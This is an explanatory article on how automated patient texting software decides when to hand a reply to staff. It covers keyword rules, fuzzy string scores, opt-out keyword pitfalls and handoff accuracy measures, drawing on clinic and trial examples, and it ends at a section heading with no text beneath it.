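# Confidence-based handoff in automated patient messaging: when software should pass a text to staff

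## How automated patient texting works and where staff come in

In automated patient texting, software sends text messages to patients and acts on their replies. Hospitals and clinics use it to remind people of appointments, check on them after surgery or a hospital stay, and send health advice over several months. The software can handle many replies alone. The rest need a handoff, which means the software passes the message to staff instead of acting on it. In a confidence-based system, the software gives its interpretation of each message a score, acts on the message only if the score is high enough, and hands off the rest.

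Texting programmes vary in how much the computer does. Marko-Holguin, Cordel and colleagues (2019), in *A Two-Way Interactive Text Messaging Application for Low-Income Patients*, distinguish texting between people, texting between a computer and a person, and a hybrid in which the computer sends bulk messages and a person answers the replies. In their own tool, for families of children with chronic illnesses, the computer also answered some replies. One text gave the details of a ride to the clinic, and parents replied 1 or Y to keep it, or 2 or N to cancel. Parents who kept the ride got an automatic thank-you, and those who cancelled got a message that a community health worker would call to rearrange. *Centering healthcare workers in digital health design* describes a programme at an HIV clinic in Malawi that relies more on staff. Reminders go out automatically, but health workers follow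 up on the replies, and patients may write at any time and in any language.

### A reminder and a check-in

University College London Hospitals' *SMS appointment reminder service* texts patients seven days before an appointment. If the text allows replies, patients can send one of three words followed by the four-digit code in the text: YES to confirm, REBOOK to give up the date and wait for the hospital to arrange another, or CANCEL to end the booking. If they don't reply, the appointment stands.

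Cancelling and rebooking an appointment have very different consequences. After a CANCEL, UCLH may discharge the patient to their GP (family doctor). Countess of Chester Hospital's *Appointment Reminder Service* describes a stricter policy, in which a booking clerk acts on REBOOK but CANCEL sends the patient's care back to the GP with no further appointment. A patient who texts "can't do Tuesday sorry" could mean either. The intent of a message is what the patient wants or reports, such as to confirm, to cancel or to mention a symptom, and a wrong guess about it here could mean the patient loses their place with a specialist.

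The University of Pennsylvania Health System ran a randomised trial of automated check-in texts, sent to patients for 30 days after they left hospital, often at first and then less so. *Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* (Profka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system worked. A typical text asked "Is there anything we can help you with today?" and the software accepted only Y, Yes, N or No. If the patient answered no, nothing more happened. If the patient answered yes, a second text asked them to choose a category of need, such as help with medicines, and the software put the request in an inbox in the electronic health record so that the practice could phone them. Patients could also text "Call" at any time. The software answered any other text with an automatic message that it did not understand and a list of the valid choices.

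In an earlier pilot at one practice, Bressman, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*, counted 301 requests for help across 430 enrolments, about 1.4 a day, which the staff considered manageable. The practice's nurses usually phoned patients soon after discharge, and they kept doing so during the pilot, though the calls took time and often went unanswered. Patients at the pilot practice had 41% lower odds of needing acute care within 30 days, but the larger trial found no significant reduction in readmissions. Landon, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding mHealth Engagement Among Patients With 30-Day Hospital Revisits*, looked at the 496 patients in the trial's texting arm who came back to hospital within 30 days. Only 185 of them (37%) had used the texts or the patient portal beforehand, and a handoff rule cannot help patients who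 never write.

### The steps a message passes through

Suppose a patient answers a reminder with "Yes!! but is parking free". The software first has to match this text to a patient and a question. The phone number usually identifies the patient, but Countess of Chester Hospital also texts parents and carers on a patient's behalf. A four-digit code like UCLH's can identify the appointment. The Penn software also treated a reply as an error if it came more than a day after the question.

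The software then cleans the text, which may mean putting it into lower case, trimming spaces and punctuation, and correcting common misspellings. Removing punctuation can change the meaning of a reply. If a puzzled patient writes "yes?", the software may treat it as a confirmation once the question mark is gone. Patients' texts are also messier than most writing. In *Use of a Machine Learning Program to Correctly Triage Incoming Text Messaging*, Lowres, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) trained software to sort replies to two Australian heart programmes, and gave up on one language-processing technique because of the odd grammar, abbreviations and misspellings.

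The software then interprets the message by matching it to one of the intents it can act on. In *SMSaúde*, a system for patients with HIV or tuberculosis, an algorithm checks the text against a table of keywords, tries to account for the message as a whole, and picks an automatic reply. The developers drew the keywords from texts that patients sent during early tests and from doctors' knowledge of what patients need.

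The software gives that interpretation a numerical score. With a keyword rule, which acts when a message equals or contains a listed word, the score is in effect 1 or 0. A fuzzy score, usually between 0 and 1, can measure how closely the message resembles an expected reply. A calibrated probability is harder to achieve because it has to match observed frequency, so the software must correctly read about 80% of all the messages it scores 0.8. The software compares any of these scores with a threshold, the score at which it switches between acting and handing off.

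The software then answers the patient, asks a follow-up question, or passes the message to staff. For the parking message, it could confirm the appointment and ignore the question, ask the patient to reply with only a valid word, or show the text to a clerk. The first option handles the appointment correctly but leaves the patient's question unanswered.

### Expected replies and open messages

UCLH's reminder and Penn's check-in are both the easier kind of messaging, because the software asks a question and expects one of a few replies. Most patients send a word or two, but some send something the software doesn't expect. At Rouen University Hospital in France, patients due for day surgery got a text two days ahead and could reply ALERT if they had a medical problem or needed help. Peuchot, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of Text Message Contact on Medical Safety in Outpatient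 Surgery*, report that 18 of 2,228 patients (0.81%) did so, while 139 (6.24%) sent something else, mostly to confirm that they were coming. At Penn, Profka and colleagues identified 170 "nonadapters" among the 1,731 patients who replied. These patients' messages averaged 4.6 words, and 40.8% of the messages triggered an error reply, though that figure includes replies that were only late. The error rate in the largest group of patients was 4.6%.

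A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients see their records and write to their clinic about appointments, test results or treatment. Unlike replies to an automated question, portal messages often don't answer a set question, so there is no list of valid replies. In one message, a patient may ask for a repeat prescription, mention a new rash and thank the nurse. Software that sorts these messages has to work out one or more intents from the text itself.

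### Why staff cannot read everything

Patients sent 153% more portal messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to a JAMA study by Jane Long and other researchers at NYU Langone Health, who used records from 2,067 US hospitals and 47,100 clinics. Messages per active patient rose from 0.99 to 2.50 a year (AJMC, 2026). Office visits also rose, from 2.37 to 2.77, and phone calls fell by only 6%. Messages from clinicians and other staff rose by 24%, according to Healthcare Dive. An editorial published with the study, quoted by HealthDay, concluded that messaging had grown alongside visits and calls without replacing them, and had added substantially to clinicians' workload.

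For a clinic with 10,000 active patients, those averages come to about 25,000 messages a year, or 100 every working day, up from about 40.

The 153% figure is for portals, not SMS. More telling evidence for SMS comes from TEXTME, an Australian trial that sent people with coronary heart disease four texts a week for six months, with advice on diet, exercise and smoking. The programme asked patients not to reply, but 116 of the 352 people who got the texts (32.9%) did. Redfern, Santo and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Influencing Engagement, Perceived Usefulness and Behavioral Mechanisms*, counted 308 replies from those 116 numbers. (The same paper elsewhere gives 403 replies from 134 numbers, or 38%.) Of the 308 replies, 39% were thanks and 16% were general comments, but 12% were requests to leave the programme and 7% were requests for more information, so someone had to monitor the replies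 even though the programme was not meant to receive any.

Most patient replies need no action. Lowres and colleagues report that health professionals read 3,118 replies from TEXTME and a sister programme and judged that 22% needed staff attention. Four messages needed a response within a day or two, and none was urgent. The pattern was similar in HeartHealth, a later programme that grew out of TEXTME. Sheahen, Laranjo and colleagues (2026) report in *The HeartHealth Program* that patients sent 8,288 replies over four years, 73% of them thanks or acknowledgements. That is about 40 replies a week, which the programme's four part-time staff monitored. A service of that size can manage without software to sort its replies. This becomes harder as the number of patients grows, because staff have more replies to read even though most need no action.

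### Right and wrong handoffs

A handoff decision has four possible outcomes. If the message needed staff, handing it off is right (a true positive) and keeping it is a miss (a false negative). If the message did not need staff, handing it off wastes someone's time (a false positive) and keeping it is right (a true negative). A query postpones the decision, so the message is classified by whether it is eventually handed off.

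In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 80 need staff. The software flags 300 for handoff, including 70 of the 80 that need staff. The other 230 flags are unnecessary. Of the 700 messages it doesn't flag, 10 need staff and 690 don't.

| | Needs staff | Does not need staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software hands off | 70 (true positives) | 230 (false positives) | 300 |
| Software keeps | 10 (false negatives) | 690 (true negatives) | 700 |
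| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of messages needing staff that the software hands off, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Specificity is the share of messages not needing staff that the software does not hand off, here 690 of 920, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of handoffs that needed staff, here 70 of 300, or 23%. Coverage is the share of all messages that the software handles without staff, here 70%.

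In this example, staff open 300 messages instead of 1,000, and about 23% of those need a person, compared with 8% if staff read everything. However, the software fails to hand off ten messages that needed staff. Those ten are 1% of all messages but 12.5% of the messages that needed staff, so a figure such as "1% missed" is ambiguous unless the total is stated. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The software in the example handles 760 of the 1,000 messages correctly, while software that never handed anything off would handle 920 correctly but miss all 80 that needed staff.

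Positive predictive value also depends on the mix of messages. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of the handoffs are right if 220 in 1,000 messages need staff, roughly the share in the Australian replies. If only 10 in 1,000 need staff, about 3% of the handoffs are right. A clinic therefore cannot adopt the figure from a programme whose patients write about different things.

The counts depend on people first deciding which messages needed staff. In the Australian study, two cardiac health professionals coded each message independently, and a third person settled disagreements. Each miss also counts the same, however serious it is. The ten missed messages could all be requests for a form, or one could be a hazard message, meaning one that reports something clinically dangerous, whether or not the wording is clear.

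Moving the threshold shifts messages between the two rows of the table. If the software needs a higher score before it acts, it hands off more messages, so staff miss fewer that need them but open more that don't. This helps only if the messages that need staff tend to get lower scores, which isn't guaranteed. "Chest pain since this morning" is easy to classify, so the software may score its reading close to 1 even though staff need to see the message. It is still an open question what kind of score can safely be used to decide who reads a message.

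## Keyword rules: acting only on expected replies

The simplest way to decide which replies software may act on is to list them in advance, as keyword rules do. An exact rule matches only when the whole message equals the keyword, while a "contains" rule matches when the keyword appears anywhere in the message.

### Exact matches

EXACT, dental software from Software of Excellence, fills late gaps in a dentist's diary by texting the offer of an appointment to patients on a waiting list and asking them to reply with just the word BOOK. The company's help page *Matching SMS Replies to Short Notice List Opportunities* gives the example of a patient who answers "My tooth is killing me! BOOK!BOOK!BOOK!" The software can't process this reply because it contains more than the keyword, though a receptionist would understand it. A member of staff has to open the list of replies, work out which text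 from the last 30 days the patient was answering, and book the appointment by hand. The handoff means that a person reads about the toothache, but the patient could meanwhile lose the appointment to someone who typed only BOOK. If the gap has been taken, the patient gets a text to say so.

Other systems accept more variants. MedicalDirector's *Manage Patient Replies to SMS Appointment Reminders* gives the rules for Helix, a system for medical practices. Y, Yes or Yeah confirms an appointment, and N, No or Nope declines it. Depending on the setting the practice chooses, declining either removes the appointment from the calendar and frees the slot for another patient, or leaves it on the calendar in grey until staff decide what to do. Any other reply changes the appointment's status to "Reply Unclear", and staff then confirm or decline it. PracSoft, another MedicalDirector product, ignores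 capitals and lets each practice add its own alternatives to YES, NO and STOP, according to MedicalDirector's *Patient Replies*.

Some products automate only the safer action. Dental Intel's *Engagement Confirmations* lists "I'll be there" and a thumbs-up emoji as valid confirmations, but the software doesn't recognise cancellations, so patients have to phone to cancel. This is sensible because a mistaken cancellation can give the slot to someone else, while a mistaken confirmation leaves the appointment in place, though the patient may not turn up.

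An exact rule scores every reply as 1 or 0, so a near miss gets the same score as an unrelated message. "Yes I'll be there", "yess" and "I've had chest pain since last night" may all score 0, although the first two are almost certainly confirmations. To reduce its workload, a clinic can only change the list of keywords, because any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same decisions.

A score of 1 also doesn't mean that the software is certain to be right. A patient who replies "Yes" may be thinking of a different appointment, or a relative may have answered on a shared phone. To find out how often matches are correct, the clinic would have to check a sample of them against what the patients actually wanted.

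### Matching part of a message

A "contains" rule would have booked the patient with the toothache, but it would also act on many messages that happen to include a keyword. A user of the clinic software Procentive described this problem in a complaint titled *SMS Reminder Messages should NOT automatically cancel appointments without notifying the provider*. The reminders told clients not to reply, but if a reply contained the word "Cancel", the software cancelled the appointment. It did not notify the provider, and some clients were recorded as having failed to attend. This is one user's account, but the behaviour follows directly from the rule, which would cancel the appointment even if a client wrote "Please don't cancel".

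If the software looks for letters instead of whole words, it will also find "no" inside "know" and "now". Requiring whole words fixes that, but it doesn't help with negation or with messages that contain two keywords. Messages with two keywords need an order of priority, which an ordered keyword table provides. The software checks the table's rules from the top and acts on the first one that matches.

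Suppose a clinic uses "yes" and "ok" to confirm an appointment, and "no" and "cancel" to cancel it. The table below compares an exact rule with two ordered keyword lists that match these words anywhere in the message.

| Patient's reply | Exact rule | Contains, confirm words first | Contains, cancel words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Confirms | Confirms | Confirms |
| Please don't cancel | No match | Cancels | Cancels |
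| Tuesday is not ok | No match | Confirms | Confirms |
| No problem, see you then | No match | Cancels | Cancels |
| Yes, but cancel my blood test | No match | Confirms | Cancels |
| Cancle | No match | No match | No match |

The "contains" rules get the second, third and fourth replies wrong whichever list the software checks first. For the fifth, checking the confirm words first keeps the appointment but ignores the blood test, while checking the cancel words first cancels an appointment the patient wants to keep. A more careful design would hand off to staff any reply that matches both lists.

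Developers can handle some negations by listing longer phrases first, so the software finds "don't cancel" before "cancel". But patients can also write "no need to cancel" or "I'd hate to cancel", and each of these needs its own row. New rows also cause new errors. "I'm ill, and you'll charge me if I don't cancel today" contains "don't cancel", but this patient wants to cancel.

These mistakes matter less if the only action is a handoff. For example, a clinic could send staff every message that contains "bleeding", and "no bleeding today" would take someone a few seconds to read. Some systems put a keyword filter like this in front of a statistical model. The filter still misses patients who describe bleeding in words not on its list.

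*SMSaúde*, the system for patients with HIV or tuberculosis in Mozambique, used a keyword table for a harder job, since its patients could write about anything. To add automatic replies, which an earlier version lacked, the developers and two doctors looked for patterns in messages patients had already sent and drew up a list of possible answers. The algorithm tries to take the whole message into account, which should help with negation, but the paper doesn't explain how this works. It also gives no figure for how often the algorithm chose the right answer. The team revised the system until they judged it "good enough", and they warned that patients would lose trust in it if it misunderstood them.

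A table built from past messages also depends on who sent them. For the SMSaúde pilot, the programme selected 750 adults who were on first-line HIV drugs and had basic literacy in Portuguese. Patients with other illnesses, or with weaker Portuguese, might use words that did not appear in the pilot's messages.

### Misspellings and other languages

Exact rules reject spelling variations as well as extra words. In EXACT, "Books" fails to match BOOK, so staff have to handle the reply. A clinic can add the misspellings it anticipates to its list, but short alternatives can easily clash with other words. MedicalDirector's *Appointment Reply Text Message* suggests S as an extra opt-out keyword for PracSoft patients. A Spanish speaker who shortened "sí" to S would then unsubscribe while trying to say yes.

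Several American dental systems accept Spanish confirmations. Flex Dental's *How Do I Set Keywords For Flex Confirmations?* lists "Si" as a default keyword, without the accent normally used in the Spanish word for yes. Software that ignores capitals doesn't necessarily ignore accents, so a clinic would need to test whether "Sí" also works. Adding one word also does little for a patient who then asks a question in Spanish. In the University of Pennsylvania pilot, Bressman and colleagues avoided this problem by not enrolling patients whom staff had identified as unable to text in English.

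Software can ask patients to reply with a digit, which is hard to misspell and means the same in different languages. *Usability and acceptability of a two-way texting intervention for post-operative follow-up* describes a programme in Zimbabwe that sent men daily texts for 13 days after circumcision and asked for single-digit replies. The content was tested in Shona and English. However, patients have to remember what each number stands for, and they can't use a digit to report anything the question left out.

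### Opt-out words

CANCEL is a natural answer to an appointment reminder, but many systems treat it as a request to stop all texts. Clinics usually send texts through a messaging provider, a company that connects their software to the phone networks, and the provider may apply its own keyword rules. Twilio, for example, by default blocks further texts from a clinic's number if the patient replies with a single word such as STOP, CANCEL, END or QUIT. The reply must match a keyword exactly, so "PLEASE CANCEL" doesn't trigger the block. Telnyx's *SMS Opt-Out Keywords and Stop Words* describes a similar one-word rule, and AWS's *Required opt-out keywords* also lists REMOVE and the French ARRET.

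The dental software Denticon unsubscribes patients who reply "cancel" to an appointment confirmation and leaves the visit booked, according to Planet DDS's *When our patients text cancel in response to an appointment confirmation*. The patient may believe the visit is cancelled while the dentist still expects them, and the practice can't text to check. A patient who shortens "cancel" to C confirms the visit, because Planet DDS's *Denticon Patient Communication Accepted SMS Responses* lists C as the reply for confirming and N as the reply for cancelling.

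EXACT has a similar problem. Software of Excellence's *Configuring Keywords for SMS Replies* warns that a reply of CANCEL on its own blocks the practice from texting that patient. "PLEASE CANCEL" doesn't block texts, but it doesn't cancel the appointment either. The company recommends a different keyword, such as UNABLE.

American clinics have limited room to change this. In *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024), the FCC, the US communications regulator, adopted a list of seven words or phrases that count as withdrawing consent to automated texts, including "cancel" and "end". It reasoned that people commonly use these words with a clear intention to opt out. That intention is much less clear when the previous text asked about an appointment. The sender may send one text to confirm the opt-out. That text may ask which messages the person wants to stop only if they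 had agreed to several kinds, and if they don't answer, the sender must stop them all.

According to Twilio's *Getting Started with Advanced Opt-Out for Messaging Services*, a customer can remove CANCEL from the provider's own list, but not STOP, START or HELP. That wouldn't remove CANCEL from the regulator's list. Changing the reminder is easier. Planet DDS suggests asking patients to reply N to cancel or R to reschedule. UCLH's format, in which a four-digit code follows the word CANCEL, would also avoid a block like Twilio's that is triggered by a one-word reply. A patient who opts out by accident has to text START to the number that sent the reminder, according to Planet DDS's advice to users of its Cloud 9 software.

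HELP is a more worrying case. By default, Twilio doesn't forward a text that says only HELP to the clinic's software, so no rule there can catch it. Instead, Twilio replies with a stock text about message charges and how to unsubscribe. A patient recovering from surgery could ask for help this way and get that reply, and nobody at the clinic would know. The clinic can have these messages forwarded by turning on Twilio's advanced opt-out settings.

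### When nothing matches

If a reply matches none of the keywords, the software can pass it to staff, as EXACT and Helix do, or tell the patient to try again. Passing it on takes staff time, often with little benefit. In the French day-surgery programme, most of the unexpected replies only confirmed that the patient would come. An error message takes no staff time, but the patient has to understand it and write again, and someone who is ill or confused may not.

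Marko-Holguin and colleagues tried texting with and without staff while developing their tool for low-income families. The first prototype ran on preset logic. For example, a text might ask patients to reply 1 if they slept enough or 2 if they didn't, and the software sent different advice for each answer. Over four weeks, it sent 835 texts to 95 patients, and 58 of the texts (7%) got a reply. In the second prototype, community health workers could also write to patients and answer them through a website, using editable templates. Over eight weeks, patients received 64 texts, and the response rate was 88%.

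The staff probably don't account for all of the difference. The second prototype dealt with rides, appointments and social services that particular patients needed, while the first sent general advice on topics such as exercise and sleep. The numbers were also small, with three health workers handling six or seven patients a week. The workers liked being able to adapt the templates but had to re-enter the patient's name and phone number for every exchange.

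Unlisted replies to the first prototype could also be hard to interpret. The researchers excluded 14 patients who had asked to stop the texts by replying "Stop", "I don't want to participate" or "No thanks". But one of the programme's texts suggested going for a walk with a friend and offered the reply "2=no thanks". A patient who typed "no thanks" instead of "2" might have been turning down the walk or leaving the programme. A person who could see the earlier text would at least know to ask which the patient meant.

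The University of Pennsylvania's check-in programme instead answered any unlisted reply with an error message. A patient who wrote "my leg is swollen" would have to reply again with "Yes" before the request could reach the practice.

To see how patients coped with these rules, Profka and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort the 1,731 people who sent at least one message into groups with similar texting patterns. They compared how often and how quickly patients answered check-ins, how many messages they sent a day, how long the messages were, and how many triggered an error reply.

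| Group | Patients | Mean age | Check-ins answered | Messages triggering an error | Back in hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 1,029 | 65.2 | 91.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Minimalists | 515 | 62.6 | 35.2% | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| Nonadapters | 170 | 68.9 | 39.1% | 40.8% | 20.0% |
| High-needs responders | 17 | 65.1 | 82.4% | 18.5% | 52.9% |

The rules worked well for most patients. The 170 nonadapters were about four years older than the average patient in the study, and they took almost five hours on average to answer a check-in, compared with less than an hour for the enthusiasts. They still reported needs about as often as the minimalists did, and were about as likely to return to hospital. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups. The error rate, which includes late replies, also doesn't show how many rejected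 messages described a problem that staff should have seen.

The study's averages allow a rough estimate of how many more messages staff would have received if the software had forwarded the ones it rejected. Multiplying each group's size by its daily messages and error rate gives between 1,000 and 1,400 error replies over 30 days, or about one for every two of the 2,352 patients enrolled. The enthusiasts account for about as many of these as the nonadapters because there were six times as many enthusiasts. In the earlier pilot, staff received 0.7 requests for help per enrolment, so forwarding every rejected message might have increased the number of messages they handled by more than half.

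Judging each message separately can also miss patterns across messages, such as those of the 17 high-needs responders. They sent an average of 3.1 messages a day, and 11 of them asked for a call outside the scheduled check-ins. Six were back in hospital within a week and nine within 30 days. These rates are imprecise because there were so few patients. The researchers also chose four groups partly to separate these patients from the rest, although three groups would have fitted about as well. Still, Profka and colleagues suggest that staff should proactively call patients who write unusually often or ask for help repeatedly. An exact rule would miss this pattern if it treated the fifth "Call" in two days the same as the first.

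### Whether the check-ins kept patients out of hospital

In the pilot, Bressman and colleagues compared a practice that used the texts with another practice a floor away in the same building, before and after the programme began. The share of discharges followed by an emergency visit or readmission within 30 days fell from 19.8% to 16.5% at the texting practice and rose from 15.3% to 19.4% at the other. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the programme was associated with 41% lower odds of needing acute care (95% confidence interval 8% to 62% lower). The researchers hadn't randomised patients, and more than half of the raw difference came from the comparison practice getting worse. When they added five more practices to the comparison, the reduction in odds fell to 33%.

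The randomised trial that followed covered 30 practices and 4,736 patients. All of them were due a phone call from their practice after leaving hospital, and about half also got the texts. According to mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes*, 23.9% of the patients who got texts had returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 23.4% of those who didn't. Low use doesn't explain this, since 80% of patients answered at least one text and the programme identified a need in 42%, according to *MORE-PC*, the University of Pennsylvania health system's own summary of the project.

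The trial is much stronger evidence than the pilot, and it suggests that adding these texts to a phone call doesn't keep patients out of hospital. It can't show whether the strict reply rules were the reason, because every patient in the texting group had the same rules. Testing that would require a trial in which staff read some patients' unmatched replies while other patients got the error message.

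## Fuzzy scores: how closely a reply resembles an expected one

A fuzzy score can distinguish a near miss from an unrelated message, which an exact keyword rule can't do. For example, it rates "cancle" as much closer to "cancel" than "chest pain" is. Exact matching often fails when people type freely. *A Fuzzy-Match Search Engine for Physician Directories* (Rastegar-Mojarad, Kadolph and colleagues, 2014) reports that 26% of searches for a doctor on the Marshfield Clinic's website returned nothing while the site required an exact match, and describes a fuzzy search designed to help.

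In approximate string matching, a fuzzy score measures how similar two pieces of text are. In fuzzy logic, it measures how fully something belongs to a vague category such as "urgent". The two are easy to confuse, and neither is a probability.

### Counting edits

The usual measure of how much two spellings differ is Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes, deletions and insertions that makes them identical. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* describes software that uses this distance to correct misspelled units of measurement.

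Software finds this number by filling in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the first few letters of one word and the first few letters of the other. The top row and left-hand column count letters because, for example, turning nothing into "no" takes two insertions. Every other cell takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, or the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ. The bottom right-hand cell holds the answer, which is 1 for "now" and "no".

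| | (nothing) | n | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One edit matters more in a short word than in a long one, so software often converts the distance d into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

"Now" against "no" scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. "Cancle" against "cancel" also scores 0.67, because plain edit distance counts the swapped letters as two edits in a six-letter word. A clinic that lowers its threshold to 0.65 to accept "cancle" as "cancel" will also read "now" as "no". "I can't" scores even higher against "I can", at 0.71, despite meaning the opposite, because the apostrophe and the t are only two of its seven characters, counting the space.

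Some versions of edit distance count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit. The table shows what this changes.

| Reply | Expected reply | Similarity, swap counts as two edits | Similarity, swap counts as one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancle | cancel | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| yse | yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| now | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| able | unable | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| I can't | I can | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| cancer | cancel | 0.83 | 0.83 |

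When a swap counts as one edit, a threshold of 0.8 accepts "cancle" and rejects "now" and "I can't". But it also rejects "yse", which scores the same as "now", and accepts "cancer" as "cancel". Cleaning the message can also cause false matches. If the software strips out punctuation, "I can't" becomes "I cant", which is one letter away from "I can" and is accepted with a score of 0.83.

Fuzzy scores are least reliable for short keywords, which appointment reminders tend to use. One wrong letter in a three-letter word lowers the score by a third. AutoResponder, an automatic reply program that uses Levenshtein distance, comes with the advice that similarity matching works best on longer words.

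A dictionary removes some of these errors. In *Natural language processing for disease phenotyping in UK primary care records*, Shah, Bailey and colleagues (2019) used a program that picks out diagnoses and symptoms from family doctors' notes. It corrects a word's spelling only if the word is missing from its dictionaries, so it would leave "now" and "cancer" alone. It doesn't correct swapped letters, so it wouldn't change "cancle" to "cancel".

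The program also looks for negation before it matches phrases to clinical terms, which matters because "no chest pain" scores 0.77 against "chest pain". The program found 3,313 negations in the notes of 2,000 people who had heart attacks, and doctors had ruled out chest pain most often. Patients' texts would need a similar step, with rules that also cover "cant" and "dont".

### Comparing words and sounds

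Edit distance penalises extra words as well as misspellings. The reply from the dental patient with toothache, which contained BOOK three times, would score only about 0.1 against BOOK. Some software libraries avoid this by scoring only the part of the longer text that fits best. This method would find BOOK in the patient's message, but it would also give "I can't" a perfect score against "I can", the same weakness as a "contains" rule.

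Token overlap compares whole words instead of letters. *A Semi-Automated FAQ Retrieval System for HIV/AIDS* (Thuma, 2015), a thesis about answering texted questions in Botswana, divides the number of words a message shares with a stored text by the number of words in the message. If the expected reply is "please cancel my appointment", then "please don't cancel my appointment" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8, while "I can't make it" shares none and scores 0.

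In a harder example from Thuma, someone asks "Is HIV/AIDS gender based to some extent?" and the stored question is "Does HIV/AIDS affect women differently from men?" The stored answer would help, but the questions share only one word, so the overlap is one in seven, or 0.14.

Text-message spellings cause problems for both methods. Adesina, Agbele and colleagues (2014), in *Text messaging and retrieval techniques for a mobile health information system*, found more than 20 versions of "tomorrow" in questions they had collected for an HIV information service. One of these, "tmrrw", has a similarity of 0.63 to "tomorrow", the same score as "borrow". Another, "2moz", scores only 0.25.

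Phonetic matching compares how words sound. NHS England's *Person_ID Handbook* sets out the rules of Soundex, which turns a name into its first letter and three digits. Similar consonants share a digit, so M and N are both 5. Soundex ignores vowels and the letters H, W and Y, drops repeated digits, and adds zeros if the code is too short. "Tomorrow" and "tmrrw" both become T560, while "borrow" becomes B600.

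Soundex also gives "cancle" and "cancel" the same code. But it gives "no" and "now" the same code, although they sound different. "Know", which sounds like "no", gets a different code because it starts with K. NHS England uses Soundex to compare people's names. Such errors matter less there because the software also checks details such as the date of birth.

Matching replies against a list of accepted misspellings would avoid confusing "now" with "no". *A Text Messaging Intervention to Support Latinx Family Caregivers* describes such a list in a programme for relatives of people with dementia. The programme accepts "Behavour" and "Behaviours" for the keyword "Behavior".

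### Fuzzy logic and degrees of membership

Fuzzy logic deals with categories that have no sharp boundary. It is based on fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 1965. A thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas in ordinary set theory it either belongs to a set or doesn't.

Suppose a clinic defines "high fever" so that membership rises steadily from 0 at 37.5°C to 1 at 38.5°C. A patient who texts that their temperature is 38.2°C has a membership of 0.7 in "high fever". In Zadeh's system, "and" takes the minimum of two memberships, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" subtracts a membership from 1. If the clinic treats a message as urgent when the fever is high and the wound is red, and the redness has a membership of 0.4, the message's membership in "urgent" is 0.4. If the clinic also treats severe pain as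 urgent, and the pain has a membership of 0.7, combining the two rules with "or" raises the message's membership in "urgent" to 0.7.

The membership of 0.7 describes only how well the message fits the clinic's definitions, not the probability that the patient needs urgent care. The clinic could change it by starting the fever scale at 37°C instead of 37.5°C. Staff would have to check outcomes to learn how many patients with this score need urgent care, which could be 5 in 100 or 90 in 100.

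The arithmetic also differs from that of probability. A message with a membership of 0.7 in "urgent" has a membership of 0.3 in "not urgent". Its membership in "urgent and not urgent" is the smaller of the two, 0.3, whereas the probability that a message is both is 0.

These rules can also hide a build-up of symptoms. If a patient reports three mildly worrying symptoms, each with a membership of 0.4 in "urgent", joining them with "or" gives 0.4, the same score as for a patient with only one of them. A nurse would probably worry more about the patient with three. The clinic can write a rule for that combination, but it has to think of the combination in advance, much as it does with phrases for a keyword table.

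### Best match, minimum score and margin

Software that uses string similarity usually compares a reply with every expected reply and picks the best match. It acts on that match only if the score reaches a minimum and beats the second-best score by a set margin. Otherwise it passes the message to staff.

Suppose a clinic accepts BOOK to take an offered appointment, REBOOK to change one and CANCEL to cancel one. It sets a minimum score of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, and counts a swap as one edit.

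| Patient's reply | Best match | Runner-up | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | BOOK, 0.80 | REBOOK, 0.50 | Books |
| Cancle | CANCEL, 0.83 | None above 0 | Cancels |
| Rbook | REBOOK, 0.83 | BOOK, 0.80 | Hands off, because the margin is too small |
| Can't | CANCEL, 0.50 | None above 0 | Hands off, because the score is too low |
| Cancer | CANCEL, 0.83 | None above 0 | Cancels |

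The margin is useful for "rbook", which could easily be a mistyped version of either keyword. It doesn't help with "cancer", because the other keywords are even less similar. A wide margin means only that the best match is closer than the other keywords on the clinic's list, and the patient may have meant something that isn't on the list.

When NHS England links health records to people, it requires the best match to beat the next by a margin but sets no minimum score. NHS England's *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm* explains that, if simpler checks fail, the software averages similarity scores for name, date of birth, gender and postcode. It returns the record with the highest average unless another is within 5 points. In one example, a record for "Zöe Ó Briain" scores 98 against one person and 94 against another, so the software returns neither.

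NHS England doesn't need a minimum score because its software scores only records that already match on date of birth and certain other details, which in practice keeps nearly all the scores above 50 out of 100. Patients' texts aren't screened this way. One of the clinic's keywords will always be the closest to "chest pain", however poor the match, so a texting system needs a minimum.

The UK Department for Education's software for finding children's NHS numbers uses two cut-offs. By default, staff can use a match without review if it scores at least 0.95, while a score from 0.85 up to 0.95 counts only as a potential match. The software gives a separate result, "ManyMatch", when several people fit and it can't choose between them. A texting system could make the same distinction, so that a clerk who opens the reply "rbook" sees that the choice is between two keywords.

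### How developers choose cut-offs

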